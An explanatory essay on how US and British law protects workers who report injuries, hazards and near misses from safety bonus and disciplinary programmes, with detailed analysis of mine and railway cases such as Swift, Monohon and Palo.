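# Protecting employees who report safety incidents from disciplinary and incentive programmes

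## How a safety programme can punish reporting

Employers commonly try to reduce accidents by disciplining staff who have them, or by paying a bonus that staff lose when an accident is recorded. Either policy can also reduce reporting, because a person who reports an injury may receive a warning or cost their colleagues money. Laws in the United States and Britain forbid employers to punish certain safety reports, and tribunals and regulators have had to decide when a general programme, often a well-meant one, breaks those laws. Companies that develop AI systems face a similar problem because they depend on their staff to report model failures, meaning behaviour by an AI system, in testing or in use, that breaches its developer's safety limits or instructions.

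A coal miner at the Marshall County Mine in the United States hurt his shoulder at work and did not report it because he "didn't want to screw everybody", according to Levi Allen, a former president of the local union. The employer's bonus plan paid production crews according to how far they advanced the coal face in a shift. The whole crew lost that shift's bonus if any member had a lost-time accident (an injury that keeps someone off work). A miner who left early to have an injury looked at also lost his own bonus, because the plan required him to be there for the entire shift. Allen was testifying in *Secretary of Labor v. Monongalia County Coal Company*, a case that went to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), the US tribunal for mine safety disputes. He was repeating what the miner had told him, so the evidence is second-hand, though the mine operators called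 no miner to contradict it.

### The report and the event behind it

A protected report is one that the law forbids an employer to punish, whether it concerns an injury, hazard, incident or breach. The underlying event is what the report describes, such as an injury, an error or a failure. An employer may usually discipline someone for their part in the underlying event, such as working without a harness, but not for reporting it. In practice, the employer often learns of the event only because somebody reported it, and then it is hard to tell whether the discipline is for the event or the report.

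*Investigating accidents and incidents*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, defines a near miss as an event that causes no harm but could have caused injury or ill health. ISO 45001, the international standard for managing safety at work, has much the same definition. Some researchers use the term more broadly to include unsafe acts and conditions that have not yet led to any event, according to OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia of workplace safety. Near misses are unusually easy to hide because they leave no clinic record and no absence from work. If the people who saw one keep quiet, the employer will probably never know.

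A disciplinary programme is a set of standing rules that impose warnings, points, suspension or dismissal after specified events. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calls these programmes demerit systems. A rule that punishes workers for not wearing protective gear may have no effect on reporting, GAO found, but a rule that moves from warnings to dismissal as a worker's injuries accumulate penalises workers who report their injuries.

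An incentive programme gives or withholds a bonus, prize or rating according to some measure, such as output or recorded incidents. It is rate-based if the reward depends on a low number of recorded injuries or incidents, as in GAO's example of a $100 bonus for a year with no reported injury. In *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs and Post-Incident Drug Testing* (2018), Kim Stille, then acting head of enforcement programmes at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, described programmes that rate managers on their unit's lack of injuries. Such managers have their own reason to want fewer reports. Other incentive programmes reward workers' actions, for instance by giving a gift card for pointing out a hazard.

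GAO estimated from a survey that in 2010 almost 70% of US manufacturers had a demerit system, 22% had a rate-based programme and 14% rewarded safe behaviour. Those figures are old and cover only manufacturing. GAO also described the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. GAO did not claim that the bonuses caused the fear or the explosion, but the case shows that an employer can reward low injury rates while its workers are afraid to report hazards.

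### When hiding an injury pays

Take a worker who cares only about money. Call her bonus B. If she reports the injury, she loses B for certain. If she hides it, she keeps the bonus unless the employer finds out, which happens with probability d. In that case she loses the bonus after all and pays a penalty P for the concealment. Her expected cost of hiding is therefore d(B + P), and hiding pays when

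d(B + P) < B, which rearranges to P < B(1 − d)/d.

With a bonus of $1,000 and one chance in five of discovery (d = 0.2), the threshold is $1,000 × 0.8 / 0.2 = $4,000. A $3,000 fine for concealment, three times the bonus, is still too small, because hiding an incident costs the employee $800 on average and reporting it costs $1,000. If the chance of discovery falls to one in ten, the threshold rises to $9,000.

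An employer can also use the formula to find the largest bonus it can attach to a clean record before workers gain by hiding an incident. With a penalty of $1,000 and d = 0.2, the limit is $250, a small bonus. The same formula applies to disciplinary programmes if B stands for whatever the worker loses through a warning or suspension.

The experts GAO interviewed similarly thought workers were least likely to report an injury when it was minor or easy to hide (a low d) and the reward was large (a high B).

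Workers deciding whether to report an injury consider more than B, P and d. In the shoulder case, the pressure came from the crew. Robert Peters and Carin Kosmoski, researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), describe the same pressure in *Why miners report or do not report safety relevant information*, which draws on visits to five underground coal mines between 2009 and 2012. One miner told the NIOSH team about an injured man who kept quiet because his whole shift would be angry with him for spoiling the bonus. Another said that anyone who reported an injury during one bonus-paying job might as well leave the mine.

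Loyalty to coworkers can discourage reporting, just as fear can. A miner who counts the losses of an eight-person crew as his own should put $8,000 into the formula instead of $1,000, which raises the penalty needed to make him report from $4,000 to $32,000. Peters and Kosmoski note that group bonuses can lead workers to watch out for one another and fix unsafe conditions before anyone gets hurt. If someone is hurt anyway, the same bonuses can discourage workers from reporting it.

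A worker may also fear that she will lose her job if she reports. If she sees even a 2% chance of losing a year's pay of $60,000, her expected loss is $1,200, which is more than the bonus. This fear can keep her quiet even if it is inaccurate, and it seems to be common. NIOSH surveyed 1,356 miners at the five mines, and only 45.7% of respondents agreed that management "does not tolerate retaliation of any kind for raising concerns". Fear can also encourage reporting if the employer dismisses people for concealing incidents, but only if the worker believes that someone will find out.

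Some workers do not report because they do not think they have anything to report. In the case study *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, workers mentioned fear of reprisal and of losing their usual job, but some also saw pain as an ordinary result of work or ageing. Changing the bonus would not prompt workers who see their pain this way to report it.

Some workers will report out of conscience despite the incentive to hide an incident. In the example with a $1,000 bonus and d = 0.2, reporting costs a worker $1,000, while hiding costs $200 on average even when the employer sets no penalty. A worker who would give up more than $800 to avoid the deceit will therefore report, and presumably many people would. But under a scheme that relies on them, the most honest staff lose their bonuses and the others report least.

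### Retaliation and interference

Retaliation is action against a particular employee because of a protected report. Sacking the man with the bad shoulder for reporting it would have been retaliation. Interference is a rule or act that tends to deter protected reports, even if the employer hasn't punished anyone. The miners' union and the government alleged that the bonus plans were interference.

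Commissioners Mary Lu Jordan and Robert Cohen of FMSHRC illustrated the difference with a hypothetical mine that has just opened with a new workforce. Its bonus plan denies the bonus to any miner who complains to government mine inspectors. The plan deters complaints from its first day, even though nobody has complained yet and so there is nobody to retaliate against.

Retaliation and interference cases require different evidence. A retaliation case is about why the employer acted against one person, so it depends on emails, timing and how the employer treated others who did the same thing. Jordan and Cohen thought an interference case is about how the rule affects people's willingness to report. Their two colleagues on the case thought interference also requires proof of motive, and the Commission split evenly. The disagreement matters because people who stay silent because of a bonus plan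 never made a report, so they have no retaliation claim.

### The laws and who decides cases under them

Section 105(c) of the US Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 (the Mine Act) forbids both discrimination against miners who exercise their safety rights and interference with those rights. *Interference Violations*, by the law firm Dinsmore, explains that a miner complains to the Secretary of Labor. An administrative law judge hears the case, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC) can review the judge's decision, and a federal court of appeals can review FMSHRC's.

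Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers most other private-sector employees in the United States. It bars an employer from discharging or "in any manner" discriminating against an employee for exercising rights under that Act. An OSHA fact sheet lists reporting an injury and raising a concern with the employer among those rights. The employee has 30 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary investigates and finds a violation, the Secretary sues in a federal district court. Employees cannot sue under the section themselves, so a worker whose complaint the Secretary turns down cannot pursue it further under this law.

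Railway workers have stronger protection under the Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA). Section 20109 of title 49 of the U.S. Code expressly covers an employee who notifies the railway of a work-related injury or reports a hazardous condition in good faith. The employee has 180 days to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, and OSHA has handled these complaints since 2007. Cases then go to Department of Labor judges and the department's Administrative Review Board, with appeal to a federal court of appeals. If the Secretary has issued no final decision after 210 days, and the employee did not cause the delay, the employee can bring a new case in federal district court and ask for a jury.

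Of these three American statutes, only the Mine Act contains a general ban on interference. In the railway statute, the word "interfere" applies only to an injured employee's medical treatment.

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects people who raise certain health and safety matters or make certain whistleblowing disclosures. The protection covers dismissal and lesser ill-treatment, which the Act calls detriment. Employment tribunals hear the claims. Appeals on points of law go to the Employment Appeal Tribunal, then to the Court of Appeal or, in Scotland, the Court of Session.

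### Causes and standards of proof

Suppose a railway dismisses a track worker a week after she reports a hurt knee. The railway says she hurt it by ignoring a safety rule, while she says her supervisor was furious about the report. Both may be true. If so, the outcome depends on how far the law requires her report to have contributed to the dismissal and on what each side has to prove.

A but-for cause is one without which the employer would not have made the decision. If the railway would have dismissed anyone who broke that rule, her report was not a but-for cause. A contributing factor is one that played any part in the decision, and her report may well have been one. The FRSA uses this lower test and forbids discipline that is due "in whole or in part" to a protected report. The employment law firm Zuckerman Law calls this an intentionally low bar and quotes a 2013 decision in which the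 Administrative Review Board held that the employee does not have to prove motive or animus. Some federal courts have read the test more narrowly.

The track worker must prove that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, which is the ordinary standard of proof in civil cases. The railway can still win by showing that it would have dismissed her anyway, but it must do so by clear and convincing evidence, a standard above "more likely than not" and below the criminal one. A judge who thinks only that the railway would probably have dismissed her anyway should therefore find for her. Section 11(c) has no such rule. It uses the word "because", which American courts ordinarily take to mean a but-for cause, so she would probably lose on the same evidence.

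## Deciding whether a report is protected

The track worker with the hurt knee has a retaliation claim under a statute only if that statute protects her report. A tribunal therefore first considers what she reported, whom she told, what she believed at the time and, less often, how she put it. If her report fails on one of these points, she loses under that statute even if the railway admits it dismissed her for speaking up.

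### Injuries, hazards and near misses

Some laws, such as OSHA's recordkeeping regulation, 29 CFR 1904.35(b)(1)(iv), protect reports of injuries but not of hazards. In their *Joint Letter to Class I railroad CEOs* (2024), OSHA and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, describe the regulation as a ban on discriminating against employees for reporting work-related injuries or illnesses. A near miss is neither, so an employee who reports one has to rely on section 11(c) instead.

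The FRSA covers injuries and hazards in separate provisions. The injury provision protects reports of a colleague's injury as well as the employee's own, and the hazard provision protects "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition". The Mine Act covers complaints about an "alleged danger or safety or health violation", and FMSHRC held in *Swift* (1994) that a miner's injury report is protected even if he makes no safety complaint.

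Railways have argued that a hazard must be something physical that has already caused harm. Daniel Monohon inspected track in Iowa for BNSF from a hy-rail, a pickup truck that can also run on rails. In 2012, after two inspectors without seatbelts had crashed into trains, one of them fatally, a manager reminded staff to wear their belts. Monohon objected that a belt could stop him from jumping clear of an oncoming train. The next day a supervisor found him unbelted. Monohon admitted this and fastened the belt, but repeated his concern when the supervisor asked him to commit to wearing it. BNSF dismissed him for not wearing the belt and for insubordination.

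In *Daniel Monohon v. BNSF Railway Company*, BNSF argued that Monohon's report about wearing a seatbelt on the rails described a hypothetical, not a condition. Judge Wollman (2021) rejected that argument for the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. He wrote that a condition is a state of being, and that wearing a seatbelt on the rails is one. The FRSA also does not require an accident or injury. He cited an earlier case in which a worker had warned that a heavy handle could hurt someone's back, without suggesting that it already had.

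A near miss without injury can therefore qualify, but the FRSA provision covers a condition, and a near miss is an event. A worker who reports that a wagon rolled back and almost hit her would be more likely to be protected if she also mentioned the worn brake. Britain's Employment Rights Act avoids this problem. Section 43B covers information tending to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", which includes past dangers. Sections 44 and 100, on detriment and dismissal in health and safety cases, cover circumstances at work that are harmful or potentially harmful.

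### Whom the employee tells, and how

An internal report is usually enough for protection. The US Department of Labor's *US Labor Department finds Union Pacific Railroad wrongly terminated employee* describes how Union Pacific fired a conductor who had reported an injury to management and sought treatment. OSHA found that the dismissal violated the FRSA, even though the conductor had reported the injury only to the company.

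According to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)* (2019), an employee can report a hazard to anyone, in person, by phone or by email, without using a formal channel. But to be protected under the FRSA, a report that someone has broken railway safety law must go to a public authority, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a person with power to investigate or stop the misconduct, so complaining to a colleague would not normally count.

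The Mine Act also protects complaints that miners make through their representatives, often the union. In Britain, a disclosure under section 43B can go to the employer. A worker who goes to a regulator instead must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and the conditions for going to the press are stricter still. Under sections 44 and 100, an employee whose workplace has a safety representative or safety committee must raise the matter through the representative or committee unless that is not reasonably practicable. An employee who goes straight to her manager may therefore have to rely on section 43B instead.

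Section 43B also requires the worker to disclose information. "This place is a death trap" may not be enough, whereas "the guard on the press has been missing since Monday" probably is.

### Honest belief and reasonable belief

The jury awarded Monohon $500,000, but the trial judge overturned the verdict because he thought Monohon's fear of seatbelts was not objectively reasonable. Wollman restored the verdict. He reasoned that "in good faith" means honestly, and that Congress explicitly required reasonableness when it wanted to, as in the next provision of the FRSA. That provision protects employees who refuse to work, but only if a reasonable person would see an imminent danger of death or serious injury and no time to remove it.

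He also thought the difference made practical sense. A mistaken report disrupts the railway's operations much less than a refusal to work, since the railway can ignore the report as long as it doesn't punish the person who made it.

Protecting a worker's complaint about hard hats does not permit him to work without one, although BNSF had warned that a worker who disliked them could go to court whenever the railway disciplined him for not wearing one. Monohon had broken the seatbelt rule on one day, and BNSF could have responded with coaching, as it had to earlier breaches. Its own hearing officer found that Monohon had turned a minor oversight into insubordination by discussing his objection, which made it easy for a jury to conclude that BNSF had punished him for objecting.

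Six weeks earlier, the Second Circuit had taken the same view of good faith in *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation, Inc* (2021). Cody Ziparo, a conductor, had complained that supervisors were pressing staff to make false entries in work reports, and that the stress was distracting staff from their duties. The lower court thought it unreasonable to call this a hazard and held that only physical conditions counted. The appeal court disagreed on both points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Courts Clarify Federal Railroad Safety Act Employee Protection* (2022). An unreasonable belief can still hurt the employee's case, because a jury may doubt that the employee really held it. The Second Circuit remarked in passing that an employee must not report for an improper purpose. Neither court had to decide whether someone who reports a real worry mainly to spite a supervisor would lose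 protection.

Honesty alone may not protect employees elsewhere in the United States. OSHA's 2019 guidance, which predates both rulings, also requires a reasonable belief, as the Administrative Review Board and most courts did at the time. Under the guidance, a mistaken belief can still qualify if a reasonable person with the same training and experience could have held it, and OSHA presumes good faith unless the employer produces evidence against it.

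Legislators have chosen different tests for other workers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the equivalent law for public transport staff has no good-faith condition for hazard reports, while the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers corporate fraud, requires a reasonable belief. California's AI statute requires reasonable cause. In Britain, a worker relying on section 43B must reasonably believe that the information tends to show a danger or other listed wrong and that disclosing it is in the public interest. Parliament dropped the good-faith condition in 2013, though a tribunal can still cut compensation by up to a quarter for bad faith.

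### Reporting one's own mistake

None of these laws limits protection to reports about other people. A signaller who reports that she set a route wrongly has reported a hazard and probably a breach of the rules. The railway may still discipline her for the error itself, so the protection does little to help her if nobody else saw the error and she could have kept quiet.

A protected report does not excuse other failings. Jason Hargis hurt his back one Saturday in April 2021 while handing heavy plates into a rock crusher at a Tennessee quarry. He mentioned the pain to his supervisor in passing and hoped rest would cure it. On Monday he reported that it was worse and asked for a doctor. The supervisor put him on light duty but seems to have done nothing about his request for a doctor. Vulcan, the quarry's owner, dismissed Hargis on 12 May, a month after his report. He had spent much of that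 month on medical leave for an unrelated heart procedure.

In *Jason Hargis v. Vulcan Construction Materials, LLC*, decided in August 2024, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC) found enough evidence to link Hargis's dismissal to his injury report. It held that ignoring a miner's request for medical care shows hostility to the request, even if the supervisor is smiling. Hargis still lost, because the commissioners accepted that Vulcan would have dismissed him solely for going home without cleaning or greasing properly on 10 and 11 May. Vulcan had already given him two written warnings and a suspension, mainly for leaving his area uncleaned.

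The outcome is uncomfortable, since cleaning and greasing were the tasks Vulcan had excused him from in April because of his back. The deciding fact for Jordan and colleagues was that he had left without telling anyone the work was unfinished.

### Late reports

Employers have good reason to want prompt reports, because a loose handrail may injure someone else and witnesses forget what they saw. Judge Southwick (2021), writing for the Fifth Circuit, upheld a railway's dismissal of a worker, Yowell, for failing to promptly report an injury he knew about. The court held that his eventual acknowledgement of the injury was not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The US Department of Labor (2020) had argued in its brief that the railway would have fired him for the delay even if he had never made the late report.

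Unlike Yowell, many workers don't realise straight away that they are hurt. OSHA gives the example of a railway employee who turns his ankle, finishes the shift slightly sore and wakes up the next day with a swollen joint. The FRSA protects the report he makes that morning. In *Smith-Bunge v. Wisconsin Central, Ltd* (District of Minnesota, 2014), a worker challenged a 15-day unpaid suspension for reporting a back injury six days after it happened. The railway required same-day reports, but he said he had thought the pain came from an old injury until a scan showed a new one.

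A strict deadline can also discourage reporting once it has passed. Suppose late reporting carries a 15-day unpaid suspension, and a worker realises on Tuesday that she was hurt on Monday. If she reports the injury, she is certain to lose 15 days' pay. If she keeps quiet and has a one in five chance of being found out, the penalty for not reporting would have to exceed 75 days' pay before reporting cost her less on average.

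In July 2026 the Mine Commission considered a U.S. Steel rule that required employees to report incidents and injuries to a supervisor "as soon as possible". Wanda Palo, an employee, said that a colleague had hit her with a bag of heavy tools at the end of a shift. She went to the shift manager's doorway, asked whether anyone had seen it and left. The next morning she texted her union president that the blow had twisted the pins in her hip, and a day later he told a labour relations manager. Palo did not describe the injury to management herself until 2 March, four days after the blow. She had earlier signed an agreement that made any further rule breach grounds for dismissal, and U.S. Steel dismissed her.

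Jordan and Baker (2026) ruled for Palo by two votes to one in *Wanda Palo v. United States Steel Corp*. They read the rule as requiring a report as soon as reasonably possible, and thought it reasonable for a miner used to aching after a 12-hour shift to rest overnight first. They also found signs that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. U.S. Steel had issued the disciplinary notices on 7 March, two days before it interviewed the colleague. It then said it could not determine what had happened, yet dismissed Palo for reporting it late.

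Jordan and Baker added that without the injury report there would have been no basis for discipline. Taken literally, this would connect almost every charge of late reporting to a protected report, because the employer usually learns of the delay from the late report itself. The dissenting commissioner, Marco Rajkovich, replied that U.S. Steel had punished Palo for failing to tell a supervisor, which she could have done in addition to texting the union. He also pointed to seven employees whom the company had disciplined for breaking reporting rules between 2019 and 2023. That is good evidence that the company enforced its reporting rule, but it doesn't explain why U.S. Steel punished Palo before finding out what had happened.

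An employer that already knows about an incident has less reason to punish someone for not mentioning it. In May 2026 the US Department of Labor announced an OSHA finding against Canadian Pacific Kansas City (CPKC) over a minor collision in a Kansas City rail yard in August 2024. An employee who was not there heard about it from a co-worker the same day and reported it to the Federal Railroad Administration two days later. CPKC's managers knew of the collision from radio traffic and rumours, but they did not investigate until federal inspectors came in response to the report.

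The employee, a union chairman, revealed the report while representing the workers involved at a disciplinary hearing. CPKC then charged the employee with failing to notify management and imposed a 20-day unpaid suspension. OSHA ordered the railway to cancel the suspension, clear the employee's record and pay lost wages and damages. An OSHA finding carries less weight than a court ruling, since the railway can object within 30 days and have a Department of Labor judge hear the case from the start.

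An employer has a fairly strong case for disciplining someone who knew of the injury, could have reported it and ignored a clear deadline that the employer enforces against everyone. Its case is weaker if symptoms appeared later, if managers already knew of the injury, or if the employer chose the punishment before investigating.

### Inaccurate and false reports

A mistaken report can still be protected. OSHA's guidance protects a train cleaner who reports bed bugs in a sleeping car if he honestly and reasonably believes he saw some. If an inspector then finds none, that does not prove the cleaner lied. Someone who invents an injury is not protected, because he has not acted in good faith, as the FRSA requires, and does not hold the reasonable belief that British law requires.

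Deciding whether a report is protected is harder when the employer suspects a lie. In *Ray v. Union Pacific Railroad*, the company charged an injured worker in 2009 with breaking its rules on honesty and on reporting injuries immediately. A worker who at first thought nothing of the pain can face either charge. If he says he was hurt last week, he has reported late, but if he says he only noticed today, a sceptical manager may accuse him of lying.

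If the worker told the truth, the report remains protected whatever the manager suspected. Causation then determines whether the manager's sincere mistake gives the employer a defence.

The laws compare as follows.

| Law | What the report must concern | Who can receive it | Belief required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Act, section 105(c) | An alleged danger or a safety or health violation; injuries also count | The mine operator or its agent, the miners' representative, or the government | None stated in the text |
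| FRSA, injury reports | A work-related injury or illness of any employee | The railway or the Secretary of Transportation | Good faith; OSHA's guidance adds a reasonable belief |
| FRSA, hazard reports | A hazardous safety or security condition | No particular person | Honest belief in the Second and Eighth Circuits; OSHA's 2019 guidance adds reasonableness |
| FRSA, reports of violations | A breach of federal railway safety or security law | A public authority, Congress, a supervisor or someone with power to investigate | Good faith and a reasonable belief |
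| OSHA recordkeeping rule | A work-related injury or illness | None specified; in practice the employer | None stated |
| Employment Rights Act, section 43B | Information tending to show danger to health or safety, a breach of a legal obligation or another listed wrong | The employer; regulators and others on further conditions | Reasonable belief in the wrong and in the public interest of disclosing it |
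| Employment Rights Act, sections 44 and 100 | Circumstances at work that are harmful or potentially harmful to health or safety | The employer, through a safety representative or committee where practicable | Reasonable belief |

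## Reading the rules of a disciplinary programme

An employer can accept that injury reports are protected and still argue that its programme punishes injuries, not reports. Consolidation Coal (Consol) argued this about a programme at Dilworth Mine, its underground coal mine in Pennsylvania, in a case usually called *Swift* that ran from 1990 to 1994. A judge and three commissioners read the same short set of rules and disagreed about whether Consol could punish the injury without also punishing the report.

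### The Dilworth Mine rules

In the 1980s Consol's Dilworth mine apparently had the worst safety record in the company's Eastern Division. It also had a determined union safety committee, whose complaints led federal inspectors to cite Consol for failing to report injuries. The mine's superintendent introduced a programme for "high risk" employees in October 1988. After the union had it voided in arbitration, Consol started essentially the same programme again on 1 January 1990. Melick (1992) reproduced the rules, which had three steps, in *Swift, Snyder & Cunningham v. Consolidation Coal*.

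| Step | The miner's injuries | Consol's response |
|---|---|---|
| I | Four in 18 working months | Counselling and a "High Risk" label |
| II | One more within 12 working months | Counselling, a two-day unpaid suspension and a safety awareness session |
| III | One more within the next 12 working months | Suspension with intent to discharge |

A miner on Step I or II cleared his record by working 12 months without an injury. Consol extended this period for layoffs and long sickness, so a miner could not clear his record by staying at home.

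A miner could therefore lose his job after six injuries in three and a half years, even if none was serious. Consol counted any injury from a work incident, including those too minor for the mine to have to report to the government. An injury could count even if the miner was not at fault. Managers could exclude one only in a "rare situation", when they found "absolutely no culpability" and thought excluding it would help safety.

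Randy Cunningham reached Step I with four accidents. In one, an elevator door struck him while his foreman operated the controls. In another, he pulled some levers as instructed and oil sprayed into his face. But a miner who injured somebody else got no mark unless he was hurt too.

Consol could already discipline miners for breaking safety rules, and the programme expressly preserved that power. It also let Consol punish miners for being injured, without having to show that they had done anything wrong. This has some merit, since a miner who keeps getting hurt may be careless in ways that no supervisor sees. Even the miners' lawyer accepted that the programme had led employees to take extra care.

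Three weeks after the programme began, Cunningham, Larry Swift and Mark Snyder, all members of the safety committee, complained to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal mine inspectorate. MSHA found no violation and the Secretary of Labor declined to sue. Unlike section 11(c), the Mine Act let the three men bring the case themselves.

### Three readings of the same rules

Consol mainly argued that nobody has a legal right to be injured, so an employer may punish injuries. The judge, Gary Melick, agreed that there is no such right. But he pointed out that Consol counted only reported injuries against miners, which gave them an obvious reason to stay silent. In Melick's view, injury and report were "inextricably interrelated" under this programme, and Consol was in effect disciplining people for reporting. He ordered Consol to stop all discipline under the programme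 and to remove past discipline from its records.

He also noted that an injury nobody reported would be missing from the mine's returns to the government, and that the hazard that caused it would probably stay uncorrected. The employer's figures therefore improved when miners did not report injuries.

The mine safety commission, FMSHRC, reversed him by two votes to one in February 1994. Holen and Backley (1994), in *L. Swift, M Snyder & R. Cunningham v. Consolidation Coal*, agreed that miners have a protected right to report injuries, but held that getting hurt and reporting it are "distinct events", since a colleague may make the report. The programme told miners to report injuries and threatened them with discipline only for being injured. It also applied to everyone at the mine.

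The majority worried that Melick's reasoning would make even a programme that punishes only miners who are at fault unlawful. A careless miner also has a reason to stay silent, and under that reasoning, such a reason is enough to make a programme unlawful. They thought the fairness of punishing blameless miners was a matter for the union and the company to bargain over.

Joyce Doyle, the dissenting commissioner, thought it irrelevant that a colleague could make the report. Paragraph 2 of the programme required each injured miner to report his own injury and fill in a form. A miner who obeyed that paragraph gave Consol the information it used to discipline him.

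Holen and Backley cited an earlier case, *Pack*, in which the Commission had upheld a company rule requiring employees to report unsafe conditions. Doyle replied that the company in *Pack* had not punished anyone for obeying the rule. Pack lost his job because he failed to report. The safety rules at the Dilworth mine required miners to report injuries, but a miner who did so got a mark towards suspension.

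Doyle's objection was narrower than the majority feared. She would have struck down programmes that require a miner to report his injury and then punish him based on that report alone, but allowed programmes aimed at unsafe conduct, even if the person at fault was sometimes the one who reported it.

### The facial test

The majority and Doyle both started from the facial test, which judges a programme by its written terms alone. Holen and Backley wrote that miners must show that the "explicit terms" of a policy "plainly interfere" with Mine Act rights or discriminate against a protected class. The employer's motive and its treatment of particular people do not matter at this stage. If the miners succeed, the employer cannot defend the policy by showing good intentions or a sound business reason.

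They attributed the test to a 1990 decision, *Price and Vacha v. Jim Walter Resources*, although the phrase "explicit terms" seems to be their own. In that case, FMSHRC asked whether a drug-testing programme, or the enforcement of any part of it, conflicted with rights under the Mine Act. It stressed that it was not a "super grievance board" with power to decide whether a company's policy was wise or fair.

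Jim Walter Resources, an Alabama coal company, introduced random drug tests for employees whose job or elected office involved safety duties. The only hourly workers covered were members of the union safety committees. Some members resigned over the tests and others refused to stand for election, according to the copy of the decision in *Secretary of Labor o/b/o Price v. Jim Walter Resources, Inc* on Ezel, a legal research website. The judge held the rule unlawful on its face, partly because it weakened the committees.

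FMSHRC disagreed. The rule also covered supervisors, who count as miners under the Act, and the company had good reason to begin testing with safety jobs. Miners' hostility to a policy did not make it unlawful. The company's business reasons helped it here, although under *Swift* such reasons are no defence. The two decisions are consistent if a business reason can help show that a rule does not discriminate, but cannot justify a rule that does.

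Employers sometimes fail the test. In *Carney* (1979), the Commission struck down a policy that required safety committee members to get management's permission before leaving work for safety duties. The policy made it harder to complain to the government, though it did not forbid anyone to do so. Doyle thought the Dilworth programme was much the same.

The facial test excludes evidence of how miners responded to the rules, although the Dilworth miners had such evidence. Swift testified that many employees had told him they would not report accidents if they could avoid it, and that he knew of four accidents that miners had not reported because of the programme. One man with a back injury was afraid he would lose his job if he reported it. Swift had to persuade another, who needed stitches, to report his injury. Cunningham said that if he were hurt again he would leave the mine without reporting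 it and see his own doctor.

Most of this evidence is second-hand, and four accidents is a small number. Cunningham was speaking for himself, though, and Doyle observed that nothing in the record contradicted the miners. She treated the testimony as a further reason to rule against Consol, which went beyond the facial test and was not necessary to her argument from paragraph 2. Such evidence matters more under an interference test based on a programme's effect. FMSHRC split on that approach in the 2018 bonus case.

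### Two altered programmes

The majority and Doyle would both have upheld a programme that disciplined only miners who injured themselves or someone else by breaking a safety rule. Melick's reasoning could count against even that programme. A miner who removes a guard and cuts his hand has a strong reason to hide the cut, and if he succeeds, Consol cannot count it. If that is enough to make a programme unlawful, many ordinary rules against unsafe work could be unlawful too, so the majority had a point.

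Doyle answered that the "driving force" of such a programme would be unsafe conduct, not the reporting of injuries. On this view, some careless miners will still keep quiet, but there is a good reason to treat them differently from blameless ones. The miner who removed the guard could have avoided punishment by leaving it in place, but Cunningham could not have avoided the elevator door and could keep a clean record only by hiding the injury. The altered programme would also discipline a miner who dropped a tool on a colleague's foot, whereas under the real one the colleague got the mark.

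For the second altered programme, suppose Consol had kept its three steps but counted an injury only if someone else, such as a foreman who saw a fall, brought it to light before the miner reported it. Melick's objection would then no longer apply, because a miner who reported his injury first would avoid the discipline he would risk by hiding it. Disciplining someone for a blameless injury would still be harsh, but it would no longer give him a reason to keep quiet.

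This programme shows that an employer can write rules that separate the injury from the report, as the majority said. It also shows that Consol had not done so. But it creates a new problem. If a colleague mentions a friend's injury, the friend will get a mark, so the colleague may decide out of loyalty not to make a report that is also protected.

Consol could instead have counted all injuries, however it learned of them, and tried harder to find hidden ones. But a miner facing the two-day suspension would still have gained by hiding an injury unless discovery was certain or Consol also penalised concealment.

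Read literally, the Dilworth rules were closer to this version than Melick acknowledged. The steps applied to an employee who "experiences" an injury, not to one who reports it, and Cunningham's foreman presumably knew about the elevator door even without a form. The majority had the stronger argument on the wording alone, but Melick's reading more accurately describes the choice facing a miner whom nobody had seen get hurt.

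Consol tried a similar argument in another case and lost. It had moved two mechanics to more dangerous work because they were so often away accompanying mine inspectors, which the Mine Act entitles miners' representatives to do. Consol said it moved them for being absent, not for accompanying inspectors. In *Secretary of Labor v. Consolidation Coal Company* (1997), FMSHRC rejected this argument because the absences were "inextricably intertwined" with the protected duties, a phrase that also appears in railway cases. The mechanics could not accompany an inspector without leaving their workshop. In *Swift* the connection was weaker, because reporting an injury does not cause the injury.

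### Motive and unequal treatment

A programme with lawful terms can still be unlawful if the employer adopted it for a bad reason or applied it unequally. The Commission sent *Swift* back to Melick to decide both points. On motive, the miners had to show that protected activity, such as their safety complaints, played some part in Consol's decision to introduce the programme. Consol could win by proving that it would have introduced the programme anyway to reduce accidents. Under the Mine Act, an employer has to prove this defence only on the ordinary civil standard, which is easier to meet than the standard for railways under the FRSA.

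Melick (1994) dismissed *Swift, Snyder & Cunningham v. Consolidation Coal* in June of that year. The miners' main evidence of motive was the order of events. The safety committee had begun investigating unreported injuries in 1984, its complaints had led to citations, and the programme followed. Melick found the timing suspicious but thought it equally reasonable to infer that Consol was responding to the mine's bad injury record. Because the miners had the burden of proof, showing that their inference was equally reasonable was not enough. They had also not shown that Consol knew who had made the confidential complaints, though it probably knew that somebody had.

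The miners also argued that Consol could not have been trying to correct unsafe acts, because it counted scrapes and bruises that did not even need first aid. Swift testified that 122 of the mine's 254 miners were on the first step by June 1991. Melick replied that a programme can cover minor injuries and affect many people without being unlawfully motivated.

He was right about motive, but if Swift's figure is correct, the programme was a poor way to identify dangerous workers. Only injuries since January 1990 counted, so those 122 miners must have had at least 488 between them, or nearly one a day. Suppose that every miner was equally careful, that injuries struck at random, and that the average was 3.6 per miner over the period. The share with four or more would then be

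1 − e^(−3.6) × (1 + 3.6 + 3.6²/2 + 3.6³/6) ≈ 0.48,

and 122 out of 254 is also 48%. This does not prove that the miners were equally careful, because some average would fit any share. But it does mean that luck alone could have given nearly half the workforce a "High Risk" label.

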